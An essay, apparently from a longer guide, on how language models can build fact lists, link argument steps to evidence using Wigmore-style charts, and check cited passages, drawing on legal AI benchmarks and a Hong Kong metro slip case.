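Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, present a system that predicts court decisions step by step, and illustrate it with a claim against the company that runs Hong Kong's metro. Their one-paragraph description of the facts, together with the plaintiff's allegations, breaks down into 13 entries:

| No. | Statement | Source | Status | Gaps and conflicts |
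|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ms Chen, aged 56, slipped and fell in the south concourse of Kowloon Tong station at about 9.00 on 26 October 2009 | Not given | Presented as fact | |
| 2 | Water on the floor caused the fall | Ms Chen | Alleged, disputed | See 9–12 |
| 3 | The weather was dry | Not given | Presented as fact | |
| 4 | The station was as busy as in a morning rush hour | Not given | Presented as fact | The day was a public holiday |
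| 5 | MTR had hired an independent contractor, Winson Cleaning Services | Not given | Presented as fact | |
| 6 | Inspections took place "bi-hourly" | Not given | Presented as fact | Time of the last inspection missing |
| 7 | CCTV covered the station | Not given | Presented as fact | What it showed is missing |
| 8 | The station had warning signs | Not given | Presented as fact | Their place and wording are missing |
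| 9 | Mr Lau, an associate of Ms Chen, gave an account of the floor | His testimony | Evidence | Content missing; contradicts 10 |
| 10 | Ms Wong, a bystander, gave an account of the floor | Her testimony | Evidence | Content missing; contradicts 9 |
| 11 | Routine cleaning took place 30 minutes before the fall | Maintenance records | Evidence | |
| 12 | The records mention no spillage | Maintenance records | Evidence | A spill could go unreported |
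| 13 | Ms Chen injured her lower back and right knee | Ms Chen | Alleged | |

The most important gap is in entry 7, because the description mentions MTR's comprehensive CCTV coverage but not what the cameras recorded. Footage of the concourse between 8.30 and 9.00 might have settled whether the floor was wet. Without it, entry 7 can support an argument that MTR monitored its station, but not any statement about the floor.

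In the description, the two witnesses also contradict each other, but it is unclear which of them saw water. A model could easily assume that Mr Lau did, because he knew Ms Chen, and present that assumption as testimony in its argument. The list should leave the content of their statements blank until someone has read them.

Copying exact words helps with entry 6, where "bi-hourly" probably means every two hours, but some people use it for twice an hour. The difference affects how long a puddle could go unnoticed. The list drops the description's claims that the signs were "appropriate" and the inspections "systematic", because those are conclusions MTR would have to argue for.

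The table has no column for the side each fact favours, because the same fact can help both sides. MTR could rely on entry 11, which records that it had the floor cleaned half an hour before the fall. But cleaning often leaves a floor wet, so on a dry day Ms Chen's lawyer could suggest the cleaning as the source of the water. Labelling the entry "favours defendant" would hide that argument before anyone had thought of it.

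In a real file, every entry would also need a page reference. Shi and colleagues don't give page references or cite the judgment, so nobody can trace these statements to the evidence from the paper alone. The list is good enough for working through an argument, but a lawyer could not file anything based on it.

### Why research usually starts from found facts

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) points out that most research on predicting judgments gives the model facts that a judge has already accepted. This is largely because many courts publish their judgments, while the evidence usually stays in the case file.

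A lawyer preparing a case doesn't have these facts, because the judge usually settles them only when deciding it. Starting from them also skips the sorting and weighing the judge has already done. The judge will also have written up the facts in a way that explains the result. Shi and colleagues also used GPT-4 to add facts from the court's reasoning, so that each description would be enough to reach the court's decision. A description made this way would leave out what CCTV footage showed if the judge never discussed it, even if both sides had watched it in court.

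Findings can also change on appeal. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches 7,351 Chinese trial judgments with the appeal decisions in the same cases. Appeal courts reversed 10.7% of the trial judgments, and the dataset lists mistaken fact-finding as one of the reasons. Chinese appeal courts can re-examine the facts and admit new evidence, which appeal courts in some other countries do much less freely. An entry marked "found" should therefore give the court and the date.

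### Predicting the facts from the evidence

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when models have to start earlier. They defined a task in which a system receives the plaintiff's claims, C, and the list of evidence, Z, and predicts the facts that the judge will find, f(C, Z). A second system, g, then predicts whether the court will grant each claim in full, in part or not at all. They compared three routes to that prediction:

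- From evidence: g(C, Z)
- From evidence and predicted facts: g(C, Z, f(C, Z))
- From the facts the judge found, F: g(C, F)

Their dataset contains 657 Chinese civil cases of ten types, including unpaid wages, leases, inheritance and personal injury. The researchers retrieved 100 judgments of each type, and three legal experts removed those that described the evidence too vaguely. GPT-4o extracted the claims and evidence, which people then reviewed. Plaintiffs submitted about four items of evidence on average and defendants about two, though in roughly 40% of cases the defendant submitted none.

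Each entry should record what a document says separately from what a party offers it to prove, because the court may use the document to prove the opposite. In one case, a landlord claimed about 142,000 yuan from its tenant, a restaurant. The tenant offered a chat with the landlord's manager to prove that the restaurant had closed on 31 May 2023. The judge used the same chat to find that the tenant had not moved out before 7 July, and awarded the landlord about 36,000 yuan.

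The table shows the percentage of claims for which each general-purpose model predicted the outcome correctly:

| Model | From evidence | With predicted facts | From found facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.67 | 51.47 | 55.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.80 | 52.58 | 56.44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.09 | 48.10 | 49.45 |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.31 | 40.49 | 40.18 |
| Average | 46.72 | 48.16 | 50.46 |

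The models' accuracy was 3.7 percentage points lower on average when they worked from evidence instead of found facts. The paper reports this as a 7.42% decrease, relative to the accuracy with found facts. Predicting the facts first recovered 1.4 of those points, or 38.5% of the loss. Most of that gain came from Qwen. For GPT-4o the gain was 0.8 points, about 13 of 1,630 claims, which could easily be chance.

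All these scores are low. The courts granted 38.7% of the claims in full, so a program that always predicted complete success would be right 38.7% of the time. Llama barely beat that on any of the three routes, and two models with special legal training did worse. Even when given the judge's findings, the best model was wrong on more than 40% of the claims. Applying the law, or guessing the exact amount a court would award, evidently caused much of the difficulty. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

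The predicted facts helped least where the parties disagreed about the evidence. They raised average accuracy by 2.8 points when the defendant submitted no evidence, but by only 0.6 points when both sides submitted evidence. In the latter case, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50.91% to 49.39%. This is probably because the first stage had to choose one version of events, and the second stage treated that choice as settled. A fact list should avoid this by keeping both versions, linked to each other, until someone has a reason to prefer one.

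The order of the list can matter too. Liu and colleagues took the cases with evidence from both sides and ran them twice, once with each party's evidence first. With the defendant's evidence first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose every claim in 1.8% of cases. With the plaintiff's first, it predicted this in 18.4%, close to the true figure of 17.2%. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, so the effect varies between models. The models were also more inclined than the courts to predict complete success for the plaintiff as the plaintiff's items increasingly outnumbered the defendant's. This is a problem for a numbered list because splitting one maintenance log into six entries makes a side's evidence look larger without adding any evidence. Listing the entries by date, then running the model again with the order changed, would at least show whether a conclusion depends on the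 order.

Personal injury cases had the lowest average accuracy of the ten types, at 34%, compared with 59% for unpaid wages. Liu and colleagues suggest that wage and contract disputes usually depend on written documents, while injury cases often depend on objects and recordings, which lose detail when someone describes them in words. *Chen* is a case of this kind.

### Drafting the court's findings

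*CaseGen* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model establishes the facts more directly than outcome prediction does. It contains 500 Chinese cases and asks models to write out the facts a court would find, given the complaint, the defence and an average of eight pieces of evidence per case. GPT-4o compared each draft with the court's version and scored it from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggested that the court's own text might earn an 8.

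The scores ranged from 1.18 for LexiLaw, a small legal model, to 4.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Legal experts read drafts by three of the models for 50 cases and gave somewhat higher average scores, between 4.98 and 5.98. They also preferred GPT-4o-mini to Qwen2.5-72B, whereas GPT-4o had ranked Qwen2.5-72B higher across the full set. The automatic scores are therefore a rough guide to quality and a poor basis for choosing between similar models.

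The task was also easier than real fact-finding, where a witness may lie or a log may be missing. Published judgments usually name the evidence without reproducing it, so Li and colleagues had legal experts write the contents to match the facts the court had found. Where the evidence did not cover a fact, the experts added evidence that did, and they left out anything uncertain or possibly false. The models only had to reconstruct facts that the evidence had been written to support, yet even the best drafts fell well short of the court's text.

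### Long files

LexiLaw scored low partly because it can read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Li and colleagues cut the middle out of any longer input, including any evidence there. Newer models can read far more text, but they still miss things.

Dou and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 American civil rights cases, most of them filed in 2025, with files of roughly 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. One file of 14 documents was about as long as five novels. Each model wrote a summary, which the researchers compared with an expert's summary using a checklist of 26 items, such as the parties, the rulings and the terms of any settlement. They measured precision, the share of the model's items that matched the expert's, and recall, the share of the expert's items that the model included. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best, with 66.6% precision and 55.3% recall. For ten of the 12 models, precision was at least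 ten points higher than recall, so these models left out more than they got wrong.

Most models did worse on longer files, though GPT-5 did not. The items they missed most often, such as settlements and related cases, tend to appear only once or twice, near the end of a document. The researchers shortened oversized files by cutting the end off each document, so smaller models had little chance of finding these items. Gemini could read every file in full but still scored close to zero on settlements, although only eight cases had settlement terms. In a case like *Chen*, the decisive fact might be a single line about a leaking drinks machine on the last page of a maintenance report.

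A summary has limited space, so leaving an item out doesn't prove that the model failed to find it. Dou and colleagues therefore also had models fill in the checklist directly from the documents, in three ways:

- GPT-4.1 read the whole file at once and answered a separate question about each item. It scored 46.9 out of 100.
- Qwen3 30B-A3B, a much smaller model, worked through the file in pieces of 16,000 tokens and updated the checklist after each. It scored 38.8.
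- The same Qwen model ran as 26 agents, one for each item, which could list the documents, search them for words and open passages. It scored 43.5 and processed 59% fewer tokens than the piece-by-piece method.

For a fact list, the piece-by-piece method is better than its score suggests. It had very high recall because it read everything, and it lost points mainly because early mistakes stayed on the checklist. The scoring also relied on the experts' summaries, so a true fact missing from a summary counted against the model. A lawyer can check an entry's source and delete the entry if it is wrong, but can't check a fact that never reached the list. The searching agents were more precise but missed more facts. For example, an agent that searches for "wet" may never open the statement of a witness who said "slippery".

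Searches that return only the best-matching passage can also miss evidence that is spread across several pages. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), which tests models on professional documents of up to 2,303 pages, 72.6% of the questions need evidence from more than one page. None of the documents are litigation files, but legal facts are often scattered in the same way. The times of Ms Chen's fall, the last cleaning and the last inspection might come from three different documents.

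In *Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of AI agents doing legal work, the success rate of agents running on GPT-5.4-mini fell as the amount of source material grew. Giving them a stored summary of each document made almost no difference on average. The summaries did the most harm in tasks such as extracting and comparing individual facts, because the agents treated the summary as if it were the source. A summary is safer as an index for finding which pages to open. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) notes that a summary that keeps only the sentences that best predict the outcome can miss legally relevant facts.

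For most disputes, it makes sense to have a model read every document in pieces, adding entries without overwriting earlier ones, and then run searches for conflicts and gaps. Dou and colleagues' agents also keep a catalogue of the parts of each document they have opened. The catalogue will show if no agent has opened Ms Wong's statement, but it can't show whether a model understood what it read.

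## Linking each step of the argument to evidence

A checker can use entry numbers from the fact list to find the evidence for a step. The link also has to record the generalisation behind the inference, so the checker can see why that evidence should prove the step. Lawyers had a method for recording these links long before they had computers.

### Wigmore's charts of proof

John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence, first published this charting method in 1913. Schum (1999) explains in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* that a chart has the ultimate probandum at the top, the claim or charge that a party has to prove, such as "X murdered Y". Below it are the penultimate probanda, which are the elements of the legal rule: Y died, X killed Y, X intended to, and so on. The evidence is at the bottom, and the facts inferred from it are in between.

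The analyst first writes a key list, which numbers every proposition in the argument, including intermediate conclusions as well as facts from the file. Wigmore suggested also recording the generalisations that justify moving from one proposition to the next. The analyst then draws lines upwards from the evidence towards the final conclusion. If an item has no path to that conclusion, either the item is irrelevant or the argument has a gap.

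Schum uses the term ancillary evidence for evidence about the strength of a link in an argument. He and the statistician Joseph Kadane charted the case of Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, whom a Massachusetts court convicted in 1921 of murdering a payroll guard. A factory worker named Pelser testified that he looked out of a window and saw Sacco at the scene. A colleague testified that several workers, including Pelser, dived under a workbench when the shots were fired. The colleague's testimony is ancillary because it bears on whether Pelser could have seen Sacco, which he could not have done from under a bench, and not directly on who shot the guard. Of the 395 items of evidence in the analysis, 231 were ancillary and 164 bore directly on an element of the charge.

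### What a chart can and cannot show

Dawid, Dotto and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of graphical methods*, drew a simplified Wigmore chart of the evidence about a kitchen knife from the first trial of Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito for the murder of Meredith Kercher, a British student in Perugia. (Italy's highest court finally cleared both defendants in 2015.) They took about 50 items from the trial court's decision and asked only whether these showed that the knife was consistent with the wounds, because no item directly showed that anyone had used it to kill Kercher.

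Twenty of the items had no bearing even on that question. One was Knox's remark to her mother that she was worried about blood on the knife. A police inspector had lied to her about finding blood there, yet the court treated her worry as evidence that the knife might be the weapon. Building the chart also revealed an unstated assumption, which the team had to add themselves. A defence expert had testified that the blade entered the larger wound two or three times, but this counts against Sollecito's knife only if the real weapon was smaller.

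A chart shows whether a chain of reasoning exists, but not how plausible it is. Wigmore marked the strength of each link with symbols that stood for verbal descriptions, and he had no method for combining them. Schum used probability instead. For Pelser's testimony, the formula reduces to:

Likelihood ratio = h / (q(h − f) + f)

Here h is the chance that Pelser would identify Sacco if Sacco was there, f is the chance that he would do so if Sacco was not there, and q is the chance that Sacco was there if he did not shoot the guard. The ratio measures how many times more likely the testimony is if Sacco was the killer than if he was not. With invented values of 0.8 for h, 0.1 for f and 0.2 for q, it is about 3.3. If Pelser was under the workbench, he would be equally likely to name Sacco whether or not Sacco was there, so h equals f, the ratio is 1 and the testimony is not evidence for or against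 Sacco's guilt.

The formula also shows which numbers an analyst needs, but nobody can measure them because the shooting happened only once. Schum estimates them by judgement, guided by the ancillary evidence. A percentage that a language model attaches to a link therefore deserves no more trust than the reasons behind it.

A step with three citations may have hardly more support than a step with one, so counting links can't replace judging their strength. For example, another witness, Wade, said only that he saw a man who looked like Sacco. Anyone who fully believed Pelser would learn nothing more from Wade, since if Sacco was there, so was someone who looked like him.

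### One disputed point in *Chen v. MTR*

Ms Chen and the metro company disagree about whether the floor was wet when she fell at about nine o'clock. A model arguing for MTR might write, "The weather was dry, cleaners had been round at 8.30 and nobody had reported a spill, so the floor was dry." It could correctly cite entries 3, 11 and 12 of the fact list. Written out as a chain, the sentence contains five inferences:

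| Step | Conclusion | Rests on | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cleaners went over the spot where Ms Chen fell at about 8.30 | Entry 11: routine cleaning 30 minutes before the fall | Routine cleaning covers the whole station at the recorded time |
| B | The floor there was dry when they finished | Step A | Cleaners leave floors dry |
| C | Nobody spilled anything there before nine | Entry 12: no spillage in the records | Someone reports every spill within minutes, and staff record it at once |
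| D | Passengers carried in no rainwater | Entry 3: dry weather | On a dry day, people's shoes and umbrellas are dry |
| E | The floor was dry when Ms Chen fell | Steps B, C and D | A dry floor stays dry unless someone spills something or carries water in |

The generalisation behind step B is the most obvious problem, because cleaning often leaves a floor wet. The original sentence never states this generalisation, so a reader could easily take the cleaning as a reason to believe the floor was dry. Step A has a less obvious gap, because the case description gives the time of the cleaning but not the place.

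Step C treats the absence of a record as proof that nothing happened. In *So Kai Wing*, the earlier Hong Kong case about a lift lobby, the defendant could at least point to nine people who had crossed the lobby without reporting water. MTR's records don't identify anyone who crossed the concourse and found it dry. Entry 4 describes a rush-hour crowd, which could help either side because more people could notice a spill or cause one.

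An argument with several steps can be weak even when each step is fairly likely to hold. If each of the five inferences had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold only about 33% of the time (0.8^5). If any inference failed, the floor might still have been dry for some other reason, but this argument wouldn't show it.

MTR's lawyer could strengthen step B with ancillary evidence, such as an instruction that cleaners must dry the floor by machine. If the file contains no such evidence, the lawyer should make a weaker claim, for example that no spill appears in the records.

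Shi and colleagues print their own system's analysis of the case, which concludes that "Maintenance records and witness inconsistencies supported defendant's reasonable care demonstration". The witnesses had contradicted each other about the state of the floor. Inferring MTR's care from that would require a generalisation like "when witnesses disagree about whether a floor was wet, the owner has probably been careful", which nobody would accept. The system had linked real evidence to the wrong conclusion. The disagreement may still help MTR dispute that the floor was wet, which Ms Chen has to prove.

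Judges also rely on bad generalisations. In the Nanjing Pengyu case, another dispute about a fall, the judge assumed that only the person who caused a fall would help the victim. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures*, call the result a miscarriage of justice. A conclusion based on a bad generalisation may still be true, but it needs other support.

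### A benchmark based on Wigmore's method

Shen and colleagues turned a modified version of Wigmore's chart into a test for language models. They took 453 real criminal cases from China's public database of judgments. For each case, the model reads a description of what happened and produces a tree with evidence at the bottom and the ultimate fact at the top. The dataset contains 2,627 facts to be proved, 14,578 pieces of evidence and 16,414 generalisations, which the researchers call "experiences". The test set consists of 100 of these cases, with about 39 pieces of evidence each.

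The task has three parts:

1. The model finds the intermediate facts in the text and writes the ultimate fact.
2. It picks out the sentences that contain evidence and links each one to the intermediate facts that someone could infer from it.
3. It decides whether each link needs a generalisation and, if so, writes it.

The researchers also built an agent, a program in which a language model (here GPT-4o-mini) repeatedly chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. It has separate tools for extracting facts, extracting evidence, linking the two and writing generalisations. Other tools look up legal definitions and retrieve similar labelled examples. A checking tool has the model comment on a draft as a lawyer, a police officer and a member of the public, then decide as a judge. A reflection tool revises the result, and the agent stops when it judges the answer good enough.

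For the second part, which tests linking, the paper reports precision (the share of proposed links that match the reference answer), recall (the share of reference links found) and F1, which combines the two and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| System | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, running on GPT-4o-mini | 10.38 | 40.73 | 16.53 |
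| Qwen-max | 12.28 | 15.90 | 13.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.74 | 19.10 | 13.75 |
| LexiLaw, after training on the benchmark | 8.87 | 27.09 | 13.37 |
| GPT-4o | 9.72 | 19.84 | 13.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.48 | 13.04 | 6.69 |
| LexiLaw, before that training | 2.51 | 12.97 | 4.20 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.94 | 4.79 | 3.64 |

For a case with 40 reference links, the agent's scores would mean that it proposed about 157 links, including about 16 of the 40. A lawyer would have to look through roughly 140 links that aren't in the reference set. Shen and colleagues found that the agent and the other models tended to link evidence to facts whether or not a real inference connected them. Two of the plain models were more precise than the agent, although the paper credits the agent with better precision. The agent's advantage was in recall, as it found about twice as many of the reference links as GPT-4o.

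The third part was difficult for a different reason. In one example, the agent restated the inference from the evidence to the fact instead of supplying the general assumption behind it. For *Chen*, that would be like writing "the cleaners had been round, so the floor was dry" instead of "cleaners leave floors dry". The restatement leaves unstated the assumption the exercise is meant to expose. The agent did better on a routine drink-driving case.

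### How much the scoring lowers the results

The formula counts a link as correct only if it matches a reference link, and the reference marks evidence by sentence. Read strictly, the formula gives no credit to a model that cites two neighbouring sentences where the reference has one, which lowers both precision and recall. The score also combines two tasks, since a system can't correctly link a sentence it failed to recognise as evidence. However, errors from the first part of the test don't explain the low scores, because the models linked evidence to the reference facts.

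The reference links are also open to dispute. Dawid and colleagues found that teams working from the same list of evidence drew different links, so a model may propose a reasonable link that the annotators did not. In an earlier version of the benchmark paper, Shen and colleagues say they had a language model label the cases and then had people correct its labels. Annotators who start from the same draft may agree partly because of it. The published version describes fully manual annotation of the test set, with two law students labelling each case and a third person checking. It reports agreement above 0.93, but as a correlation, which is an odd measure for a set of links. In a separate check of only fifteen samples, reviewers judged 95% of the labels correct.

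A smaller experiment suggests that the labelling conventions matter a good deal. On a random tenth of the data, Shen and colleagues gave five models three worked examples each, and all five improved at linking. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 5.12 to 13.85. Three examples can't teach a model much about evidence, but they can show which sentences the annotators counted and how they divided them up. (The sample is too small for precise comparisons. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 5.12 on it but 13.05 on the full test.)

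Still, the scoring would have to be very wrong to account for all of the agent's low precision. Even if half of its unmatched links were reasonable, its precision would be only about 55%, and a lawyer would still have to reject nearly half of its links. Lawyers could rate a sample of the unmatched links to show how many are real errors, but the paper reports no such check.

Better models improve the results. On the same small sample, the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 reached F1 scores of 17.48 and 18.83 when given examples. The agent reached 20.08 on GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher.

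*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of true-or-false questions based on Korean court work, tests models including the more recent GPT-5.4. One of its four tasks is to judge whether a statement about a piece of evidence and the claim it is meant to prove is correct. The paper calls this task "relatively manageable", which suggests having newer models collect possible links generously and then answer a separate yes-or-no question about each. The result doesn't show that these models have solved the Chinese benchmark, because judging one proposed link is much easier than finding the right links among dozens of sentences.

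That second pass can't recover a link that nobody proposed. Across all four Korean tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 out of 1 on questions with invented content but only 0.533 on questions where something essential was missing. Guessing would score about 0.5 if true and false statements were equally common. In one example, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that gave a court's conclusion correctly but left out the evidence for it. Sorting passages by type is also easier than linking them. In *Making Judicial Reasoning Visible* (2025), a trained model sorted passages of Taiwanese criminal judgments into three kinds of reasoning with over 90% recall and about 80% precision.

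### Adding links during drafting or afterwards

A model can write its citations as it drafts, or a second pass can add them to finished text. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, using four datasets, none of them made up of case files. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, the best method that cited while writing scored 94% for correctness but included 27% of the expected citations. The best method that cited afterwards scored 75% for correctness and included 74% of the expected citations. The paper defines correctness using both precision and recall, so it is hard to see how a method that missed most of the expected citations could score 94%, unless that score leaves out claims with no citation.

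Human reviewers also preferred the later citations, judging 78% of those answers fully supported, compared with 69% for the other approach. But they found invented or out-of-place citations in 37% of the answers with later citations and 41% of the others, rates that would be unacceptable in a court filing. Nearly all the methods used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the trade-off between coverage and correctness may differ in a stronger model.

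Citing while writing takes only one pass, but *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that it depends on the model following the citation format precisely. Adding citations later has a particular danger in legal work, because the second pass starts from a conclusion and looks for something to attach to it. A plausible page can then hide the fact that the writer had no evidence for the step. (Neither approach guarantees that the cited evidence influenced the model's conclusion.)

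*VeriCite* (2025) proposes a third order of work. The system writes a first answer and verifies its claims, then selects and verifies supporting evidence and marks it with citations, and finally writes the final answer using those citations. A numbered fact list offers a similar advantage because every entry has a source before drafting begins. The model can cite entry numbers as it writes, and a second pass can check for steps that lack a citation.

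### Sentences, passages or whole documents

Research on citing evidence usually links to fairly large units of text. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 43% of studies linked to whole documents, 40% to paragraphs and only 12% to sentences. Courts that ask for page and line want more exact links, since a link to a 200-page deposition is of little use to someone checking the argument.

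However, a single sentence often depends on its neighbours. If a lawyer asks, "Was the floor wet?" and the witness answers, "Yes," the answer alone supports nothing. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the same documents into units of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models cite those units. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citation quality was usually best with units of four to eight sentences. Moving from single sentences to the best size improved citation quality by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%, and hardly changed the correctness of the answers.

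Some of that gain may come from the scoring, because a longer unit counts as relevant if any part of it is. The tests used encyclopedia articles, government reports and similar documents, not testimony. But the underlying problem applies at least as strongly to testimony, since witnesses answer in fragments and say "it" and "there". A sensible link therefore points to the whole exchange between lawyer and witness, so that the checker has the context, and marks the exact words that matter, so that the court has the page and line.

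### Evidence for and against a step

The benchmark by Shen and colleagues records only links that support a fact. In *Chen*, such a format could link the maintenance records to "the floor was dry", but it could not include the witness who contradicted that claim. Wigmore's charts can include opposing evidence. In the Kercher charts, Dawid and colleagues drew supporting evidence with vertical arrows and opposing evidence with horizontal ones.

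Ancillary evidence needs its own kind of link as well, or more than half of the items in the Sacco and Vanzetti analysis would have nowhere to go. For MTR's argument, the three kinds might look like this:

| Kind of link | Example |
|---|---|
| Supports a step | Entry 12, the absence of any recorded spillage, supports step C |
| Opposes a step | The statement of whichever witness saw water opposes step E |
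| Affects another link | A rule that staff write up spills only at the end of a shift would weaken the link between entry 12 and step C |

A model told to support a step will usually return only support, so it needs a separate instruction to look for entries that oppose the step or weaken one of its links. Models also propose links where no inference exists, so someone has to test every link, opposing or supporting, by writing out the generalisation behind it and deciding whether to believe it.

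## Checking that a cited passage supports the claim

Once each step has links to the evidence, someone has to read the cited passages and check whether they support the step's claim. A language model can do much of this reading, but it misses some unsupported claims and wrongly flags some supported ones.

### One link, step by step

Suppose the shopper's lawyer has a draft that reads, "At ten o'clock a large puddle lay by the milk, and staff walked past it." The draft cites page 12 of the other customer's testimony, where she says, "There was a puddle by the milk. It was about ten, I think. It wasn't big, maybe the size of a dinner plate."

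1. The checker splits the sentence into claims that could be true or false separately.
2. It fetches page 12 from the record itself, not from a summary.
3. It compares each claim with the page and chooses a label.
4. It reports the labels one by one, with the words that justify them.

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle lay by the milk | Supported | "There was a puddle by the milk" |
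| It was there at ten o'clock | Partly supported | She said "about ten, I think" |
| It was large | Contradicted | "It wasn't big" |
| Staff walked past it | Unsupported | The page does not mention staff |

A single assessment of the whole sentence would not show that these problems need different fixes. The lawyer has to delete "large", but may find another witness who saw the staff.

Some checks don't need a language model. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a design in which a program compares exact claims, such as amounts, with the stored values and rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve. Only claims that need interpretation go to a model. It sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the rest of the draft can't influence it. A program could also check the quotations, dates and page numbers in a brief.

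The comparison in the third step is called entailment, or natural language inference. Given a passage and a claim, a model decides whether the passage implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) uses these three labels to test descriptions of court decisions, which are legal authorities rather than case evidence. It emphasizes the "neither" cases because they show what a model does when the passage gives no evidence either way.

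A program can also check that the model's verdict is consistent with its other outputs. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the program accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the model has also rated at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and marked the evidence as covering what the claim asserts.

### How finely to split

If the checker doesn't split a sentence into separate claims, it can accept the whole sentence because one part is true. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this in its error analysis, where a model treated a statement with several parts as one unit and accepted it on partial evidence.

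*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested splitting real-world claims into parts and found that this helped when each part had its own matching evidence and reliable labels. When the evidence was coarse or the labels were unreliable, splitting made no difference or did harm. Splitting should therefore be more useful with a fact list that gives page and line references than with a citation to a whole deposition.

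Splitting a claim into parts can also lose some of its meaning. "A customer saw a puddle at ten, and at 10.40 the shopper slipped on it" means that the same puddle was there forty minutes later. A careless split gives "a customer saw a puddle at ten" and "the shopper slipped at 10.40", both of which the evidence supports. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the research it covered that guarantees a split will preserve a claim's truth. It also notes that a logically sound claim can mislead if readers infer more than the evidence supports. The checker should therefore reread the original sentence after labelling its parts.

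### Passages that only seem to support a claim

The most common mistake is citing a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. A draft might claim that staff inspected the aisle every hour and cite a page of the shop's manual that requires hourly inspections, but that page doesn't show that anyone carried them out. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) includes a prompt for checking cited cases that would also work for evidence. It instructs the model to confirm that any quoted words appear in the text, to judge the cited page rather than the whole document, and to distinguish a passage that supports the claim from one that only covers the same topic.

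Passages of this kind also mislead the models that write answers. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, gave four models legal questions after replacing the passages that answered them. The models correctly declined to answer 95% of the time when the replacements were chosen at random, but only about 74% of the time when either of two common search methods had picked them for their similarity to the question. A search program is likely to return such near misses whenever the file doesn't contain the answer.

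An allegation restated as a fact is harder to catch by comparing texts. If the complaint and the brief both say "the floor was wet", the passage entails the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* has an extra check for claims containing words such as "said" or "according to", in which a second model call checks whether the passage establishes the speaker, the statement and its time. That would help with "the manager said the floor was wet", but it would not run on the brief's sentence, which contains no such words. The checker needs the status field from the fact list, and should label the claim unsupported as a statement of fact if its only source is an allegation.

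Writers also drop qualifications. The customer's "about ten, I think" becomes "at ten", or a log with no entries between eight and eleven becomes "nobody cleaned the aisle that morning". *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking citations in scientific papers, uses the label "partially supported" for slight overstatements, missing nuance and shifts in scope. Such errors can matter a lot in a negligence case, where ten minutes may decide whether the shop had time to find the puddle.

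### GANDR's claim-by-claim audit

In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built this kind of check into a system that answers legal questions. One model call, the Drafter, writes an answer with a citation after each claim. A second, the Critic, splits the answer's explanation and application into claims and labels each one supported, partial, unsupported or miscited. Both use the same underlying model, but the Critic receives only the question, the retrieved passages and the finished draft, as a human reviewer would, and not the Drafter's reasoning.

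The researchers tested the system on 185 questions from two legal collections. The passages were legal texts and contract clauses that came with the questions, so the test did not cover witness statements or other case evidence. Two people with legal training then labelled 148 claims without seeing the Critic's labels. On the 131 claims where they agreed with each other, the results were:

| | Critic flagged it | Critic passed it | Total |
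|---|---|---|---|
| Humans doubted the claim | 77 | 11 | 88 |
| Humans found it supported | 19 | 24 | 43 |
| Total | 96 | 35 | 131 |

Of the 96 flags (a count derived from the paper's percentages), 80% were correct, and the Critic caught 88% of the doubtful claims. It was much worse at identifying the problem, and its label exactly matched the humans' only 45.8% of the time. A reviewer can use a flag as a reason to open the cited page, but shouldn't rely on the label.

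The 88% probably overstates how many errors the audit would catch in an ordinary draft. Qian and colleagues chose equal numbers of claims with each of the Critic's four labels, so three quarters of the sample were claims it had flagged. The error rate among the claims it passed is more useful. Humans doubted 11 of those 35, or 31%. Suppose the Critic passed 80 claims in an ordinary draft of 100 and flagged 20. At the same rates, about 25 of the passed claims and 16 of the flagged ones would be doubtful, so the audit would catch only 16 of 41. With just 35 passed claims in the sample, the 31% is very uncertain (the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 48%), but it is too high to justify skipping the claims that pass.

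The human check has other gaps. The two annotators were collaborators on the project, and they labelled claims that the Critic had already split, so they could not notice any it had dropped. Claims about absence are also hard to check, as the paper acknowledges. In its sample audit, the Critic flags the claim that an agreement "does not address ownership of intellectual property" because the cited clause is about revenue sharing. No single clause could support that claim, so a checker would have to read the whole agreement. Likewise, checking that "the cleaning log records no spillage" would require reading the whole log.

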